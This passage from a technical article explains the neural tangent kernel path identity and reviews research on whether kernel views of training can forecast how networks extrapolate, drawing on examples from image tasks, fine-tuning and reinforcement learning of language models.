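When training takes very small steps, each weight changes at a rate equal to minus the slope of the loss in that weight. The loss depends on the weights only through the outputs at the training points, so this slope is a sum over training points. By the chain rule, the output at any input x then changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = Σᵢ eᵢ(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ).

Here Kₜ is the empirical NTK at time t, and eᵢ measures how strongly the loss pushes up the output at training point i. If the loss is half the squared error, eᵢ is the label minus the current output. Adding up the changes over the whole of training gives

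f(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ ∫ eᵢ(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt,

where f₀ is the network's initial function. Domingos rewrites each integral as a weight multiplied by the path kernel, ∫ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt. The weight is the average of eᵢ over the course of training, and moments when Kₜ(x, xᵢ) is large count for more in this average.

The network a·(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂) from the earlier fine-tuning example shows how this works. All three parameters start at 1, and the only training input is (1, 0), with label 2, so training changes only a and b₁, which stay equal. The training input's similarity to itself is 2a², and its similarity to (0, 1) is a, so both grow during training. If training stops at time 1, the identity gives these values:

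| Input | Initial output | Path kernel with the training input | Weight of the training input | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 3.33 | 0.29 | 1.96 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1.28 | 0.31 | 1.40 |

In each row, the final output is the initial output plus the path kernel times the weight.

### Why the identity is not a forecast

The table has only one training example, but its weight differs in each row. Domingos acknowledges that his weights and initial term depend on the input. In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) require a kernel machine to have the same weights for every input, so they don't count his result as one.

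They remove this dependence for classifiers by treating the logarithm of each class probability as the network's output. The usual classification loss is then minus the output for the correct class, so eᵢ is constant throughout training. The shrinking error is now part of the kernel. With two classes, the gradient of the log-probability contains a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. This factor falls from 0.5 to 0.01 as p rises from 0.5 to 0.99.

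Bell and colleagues also drop the assumption of very small steps. Within each step, they hold the training gradients fixed and average the new input's gradient over the step. The resulting formula reproduces a network's outputs to machine precision if the network starts with the same output everywhere, which they ensure by setting the last layer to zero.

The larger problem with both versions is that the kernel depends on the training run. To compute the path kernel at a new input, someone has to train the network, save its weights along the way and calculate the input's gradient at each stage. By then they could run the finished network on that input.

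Measuring the kernel only once, after training, takes less computation but is no longer exact. The fully trained small network predicts 1.41 at (0, 1), while the final kernel gives 1.35 and the starting kernel gives 1.5. The final kernel is slightly closer here, but it doesn't describe the earlier part of training, when the errors were largest.

### What the identity does explain

The identity splits a trained network's output exactly into contributions from the initial function and from each training example. In the example, the output at (0, 1) is 1.41, of which 1 comes from the initial function and 0.41 from the training example. In a larger network, the same calculation shows which training examples raised or lowered the output on an unfamiliar input, even if training changed the features completely. Domingos describes the trained weights as a superposition of the training examples, because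 the total change in the weights is a sum of the examples' gradients.

He also argues that the identity helps explain why deep networks can fail on inputs far from their training data, as kernel methods often do in high dimension. This doesn't follow from the identity. The path kernel of a linear model is a multiple of x·x', which grows with distance, and a linear model can extrapolate a linear rule perfectly. In one of Bell and colleagues' examples, the predictions were highly confident far from any training point, where a kernel that fades with distance would have little effect.

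Domingos's identity can't show that learned features are unimportant, because it holds both for networks that generalise to new symbols in the same-or-different task and for those that don't. His boldest conclusion is that deep learning may not discover new representations. On this view, the features are the gradients of a function that the architecture fixes in advance, and gradient descent only selects among them. But in the same-or-different task, that selection determines whether a network generalises.

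### Networks that fill in shapes

Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, tested the idea on tasks with a known correct procedure. In one task, a network receives the outline of a shape and has to fill it in. One way is to go along each row of the image and switch between "outside" and "inside" at every mark on the outline, which amounts to computing a running parity of the marks in that row.

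They designed a convolutional network that could carry out this procedure on rows of 128 cells, and trained it on 10,000 examples. The network learned the procedure when its width was at least 8. After training on rows with 10 marks, its error on rows with 20 marks was about 10⁻⁷. Rows with 20 marks are outside the support of the training distribution, so the network was extrapolating.

This success was sensitive to the network's architecture and initialisation. A width of 2 is enough to represent the procedure, but networks narrower than 8 learned it only when they started very close to the hand-built solution. Slightly enlarging the filter in one convolution also prevented learning. With extra convolutions, the network learned an approximation whose error rose with the number of marks, from about 10⁻⁴ for 4 marks to 10⁻³ for 10 and 10⁻² for 20.

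For whole images, Courtois and colleagues trained a U-Net, a standard network for image-to-image tasks, on 10,000 shapes. The overlap between its output and the true shape reached 99.8% of their combined area. The network also handled some difficult new shapes, but the overlap was only 51% on a more complicated one.

They conclude that networks mostly interpolate between familiar examples, as Domingos suggested. The U-Net's failure is consistent with this, but they couldn't compute its kernel, so the experiment doesn't show whether the kernel explains the failure. The convolutional network that learned the exact procedure shows that training by gradient descent doesn't rule out extrapolation.

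Courtois and colleagues could compute the kernel for the simpler task of deciding whether the middle of a 64-cell row lies between two marks. After training on 1,024 examples, a small network classified all 2,016 possible rows correctly. Its final kernel gave the highest similarity to pairs of rows that shared exactly one mark. Otherwise, they found it very hard to tell from the kernel how the network separated the classes. With more than two marks, plain gradient descent lost accuracy outside the training set. The Adam optimiser fixed this, but they had no version of the identity for Adam.

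### Other optimisers and unfamiliar digits

In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, Guo, He and Morel (2026) extended the identity to training on random batches, with momentum, and with the optimisers RMSprop and Adam. Their formulas give the network's output averaged over the random choice of batches. For plain random-batch training, the error is of the order of the learning rate.

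Momentum carries earlier gradients forward, so the formula compares a training example's gradient at one time with the new input's gradient at later times. RMSprop and Adam rescale each parameter's step, so the kernel has to apply the same rescaling to that parameter's contribution. The error is larger for Adam, on the order of the square root of the learning rate. The theorems assume smooth networks, so they don't strictly cover ReLU, although some of the experiments use it.

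In one experiment, Guo and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits from 0 to 4. They calculated each image's gradient and drew a two-dimensional map that places images with similar gradients close together. The five training digits formed clear groups, while the digits 5 to 9 stayed mixed together. This is weak evidence about extrapolation because the network had no outputs for the new digits, so there was no correct prediction to compare with the kernel. The map also doesn't provide a numerical score.

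A more informative test used printed digits. A network trained on all ten handwritten digits was fairly accurate on printed versions of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8 but poor on 6, 7 and 9. Guo and colleagues report that accuracy was higher where the gradients for the printed images were more similar to those for the training images. The trained kernel therefore gave some indication of which shifted inputs the network would handle well, but they used only ten printed images of each digit and did not measure the correlation.

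They also propose a warning sign for extrapolation failure, which is that including a new input raises the rank of the gradient table (the number of independent directions in it). In their example, a ReLU network with six hidden units learns the line y = 2x + 1 from 100 points between 0 and 1.98. If one unit switches on only above x = 2, it never affects a training output, so training never changes it. If its output weight starts at 0.5, the unit adds 1 to the prediction at x = 4, whatever the training labels were. The gradient at such an input has a component that no combination of training gradients can match, so including the input raises the rank.

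This works because the network is so small. If a network with one output has a million parameters and 50,000 training images, the training gradients span at most 50,000 of the million directions, so almost any new image raises the rank, even one from the training distribution. In an overparameterised network, a useful warning would have to depend on how much of the new image's gradient lies outside the span and how much that part could affect the output.

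### Errors that never reach the test points

Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, use the changing kernel to study which training errors can affect predictions on other inputs. They treat the errors on all n training points as a vector, so a direction is a pattern of errors, such as "too high on the first example and too low on the second". Patterns that training can reduce make up the signal channel, and patterns that it never reduces make up the reservoir.

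For example, suppose the same input appears twice in the training data, with labels 1 and 3. The network must give both copies the same output. It can move this output to 2, but it can't reduce the remaining errors of 1 and −1. This pair of errors is in the reservoir because the two examples' gradients cancel for every weight.

Litman and Guo prove that nothing in the reservoir affects any test prediction. A pattern is in the reservoir only if it never moves the weights during training, and if the weights don't move, no output changes. The proof places no condition on the test inputs, so this part of the theory covers shifted test sets. The proof also allows the kernel to change by any amount.

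But the result is of little use for a network that fits its data exactly. Such a network has no training error left, so none of its initial error was in the reservoir and it fitted all the label noise through the signal channel. Litman and Guo attribute benign overfitting to noise held in the reservoir, but in the linear theory the interpolator fits the noise, and a shift can make that noise harmful.

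For squared error, Litman and Guo also prove that one matrix converts the total change in the training outputs into the change in the test outputs. In an experiment, the test changes calculated this way had a correlation of 0.991 with the true ones and a relative error of 0.165, even though the kernel had changed by up to 4.8 times its original size. The result holds for any test set, but calculating the matrix requires the test inputs' gradients throughout training, so, like Domingos's identity, it can only describe the test outputs after training.

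The theory's account of noise inside the signal channel does depend on the source distribution. Along a direction that contains only noise, the average gradient over fresh examples would be zero. Random batches push the weights back and forth in that direction, so their movement grows roughly with the square root of training time, while movement along a true signal grows in proportion to time. Litman and Guo use this difference in a training rule that updates a parameter only if its squared average gradient exceeds the gradient's variance across the batch divided by the batch size minus one. They report that the rule makes grokking five times faster.

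This part assumes that training and test examples could be swapped without changing the statistics. A shifted test set breaks that assumption. For instance, if most waterbirds in training appear against water, the background produces a consistent gradient, and the rule may well keep that gradient. Extrapolation can also fail without noise, as in the two-feature example, where the labels are exact.

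### Using the trained kernel for regression

Another way to test the trained kernel is to fit an ordinary kernel method with the network's final NTK and compare its predictions with the network's. *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (2026) does this for the critical temperatures of materials. In one comparison with the recorded temperatures, the error was 2.11 kelvin for the network, 2.24 for the trained kernel and 21.7 for the kernel at random initialisation. In another, the errors were 7.20, 7.61 and 31.9.

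The trained kernel therefore contains most of what this network learned, while the starting kernel contains little of it. But two methods with similar average errors can still disagree on unfamiliar inputs, so their agreement under distribution shift has to be tested separately.

The trained kernel can also show which features a network has learned. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 29, using 70% of the possible pairs. The correct solution uses waves in each number and waves in their sum. The trained kernel's 56 leading eigenvectors matched the waves in each number almost perfectly, and the next 56 included the waves in the sum, with an overlap of 26.5 out of a possible 28.

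Waves in the separate numbers were already prominent in the starting kernel. The kernel's overlap with waves in their sum was small at first and rose fastest around the time the network started to solve the held-out pairs. Measuring the kernel during training revealed this change, which the starting kernel alone could not show. But Lin knew in advance which waves to look for, and the held-out pairs were a random selection, not a shifted test set.

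In Gemma-3-270M, a small pretrained language model, the kernel's leading eigenvectors matched grammatical features such as parts of speech better than a standard analysis of the model's internal activity did. This suggests that a pretrained model's kernel contains relevant knowledge before any further training.

### Fine-tuning close to the pretrained weights

A pretrained model may need only small changes to learn a new task, so its kernel may stay nearly fixed during fine-tuning. If it does, measuring the kernel beforehand makes it possible to forecast how the fine-tuned model will extrapolate. The formula for wide networks still applies, with the pretrained model in place of the random initial function. It predicts that the model will keep its pretrained answer on any input whose gradient is orthogonal to those of the fine-tuning examples. The accuracy of an extrapolation therefore depends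 on what the model learned in pretraining as well as on the kernel.

*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) describes how Malladi and colleagues (2023) extended kernel theory to pretrained language models. They proved that fine-tuning can follow a fixed kernel under certain conditions, and that a meaningful prompt is crucial. A prompt can turn a classification task into predicting a missing word, which the model already does well. The model's outputs then start closer to the labels, which makes training lazier by the criterion of Chizat and colleagues.

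They also bounded the difference between the kernel for fine-tuning every weight and the kernel for LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. But their experiments showed that fine-tuning doesn't always behave linearly. Even where the theory correctly describes how fine-tuning proceeds, it may not give correct predictions for inputs unlike the fine-tuning data.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues make linear behaviour more likely by adding a penalty on the squared distance from the pretrained weights. Without the penalty, their upper bound on this distance grows in proportion to the training time t. With a penalty of strength λ, the factor t becomes

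(1 − e^(−λt))/λ,

which never exceeds 1/λ. For λ = 0.1 and t = 100, the factor falls from 100 to 10. A stronger penalty keeps the model closer to its linear approximation but can make it fit the new task less well.

They also bound the difference between the fine-tuned model's outputs and those of its linear approximation. The bound keeps growing with training time and applies only to the fine-tuning examples. Extending it to shifted inputs would require the model's gradients there to change as slowly with the weights as they do at the fine-tuning examples.

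They also use the kernel to forecast how well fine-tuning will work. They calculate the kernel's eigenvalues before training to compare different choices of layers to train, and report a strong correlation between the eigenvalues and the adapted model's performance. This can help with choosing layers, but the bounds behind the forecast concern the error on the fine-tuning data, so they don't show how the model will extrapolate.

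### Reinforcement learning in language models

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a common form of training after pretraining, usually stays in the kernel regime. In RLVR, a language model attempts problems such as mathematics questions, and a program rewards the answers it can confirm as correct.

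They took publicly released models and made a linear approximation of each around the model it started from. They then measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two versions' output probabilities, which is zero when the probabilities are identical.

| Fine-tuned model | Training | Divergence from the linear version | Share of weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 0.06 | 53.8% |
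| DeepCoder-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 0.125 | 45.5% |
| GT-Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement learning | 0.042 | 79.9% |
| Polaris-4B | Reinforcement learning | 0.052 | 79.3% |
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Supervised examples | 12.73 | 2.8% |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B | Supervised examples | 17.946 | 69.5% |

If the divergence uses natural logarithms, a value of 0.05 means the fine-tuned model typically gives its own outputs about 5% more probability than the linear version does. At 12.73, it typically gives them more than 300,000 times as much.

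Other measurements were consistent with this. Reinforcement learning changed the models' internal representations much less than supervised training did. In a separate comparison on 256 examples, most entries of the empirical NTK hardly changed. The share of unchanged weights is a less reliable guide to linearity, because more of Klear-Reasoner's weights stayed unchanged than in two of the reinforcement-learning models, but it was still very far from linear.

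The contrast may depend more on how much each model had to change than on the training method. Learning to reason at length from supervised examples can require a large change, while reinforcement learning starts from answers that the model already produces. Almost any approximation built around a model's starting point will be close to the model if it has barely changed. To rule this out, the table would need to include the divergence between each fine-tuned model and its starting model.

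Nguyen and colleagues built the linear approximation from the final weights, so it is not a forecast either. A forecast would have to predict those weights from the starting kernel and the rewards. Predicting them is harder than in supervised learning because the model generates its own training examples, which change as it learns.

The starting kernel did help to predict which problems a model would learn. Nguyen and colleagues measured its alignment with the labels, which is high when examples with the same label have similar gradients. In an experiment with handwritten digits, they made some classes rare in pretraining. The rarer these classes were, the lower the alignment on them and the longer the model took to master them with reinforcement learning. A language model trained on mathematics problems improved on the easy ones, which had higher alignment, but made little progress on the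 hard ones.

They also tested language models on problems from outside the training set, measuring the percentage that a model solved at least once in 128 attempts. After training on hard problems from the MATH collection, this rose from 68.8% to 69.9% on OlympiadBench, a separate set of competition problems, and fell from 53.9% to 53.0% on Minerva, another test set. After training on easy problems instead, it fell to 66.4% on OlympiadBench and 49.2% on Minerva. These scores come from the fully trained models, and the table of divergences has no separate figures for unfamiliar problems, so the results don't show whether the kernel would have predicted the gains and losses.

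Longer training weakens the linear approximation. When Nguyen and colleagues extended training on hard problems from 512 to 2,048 steps, the linear version began to diverge from the real model. The real model also solved more of the problems it had failed before training, but failed some easier ones it had previously solved.
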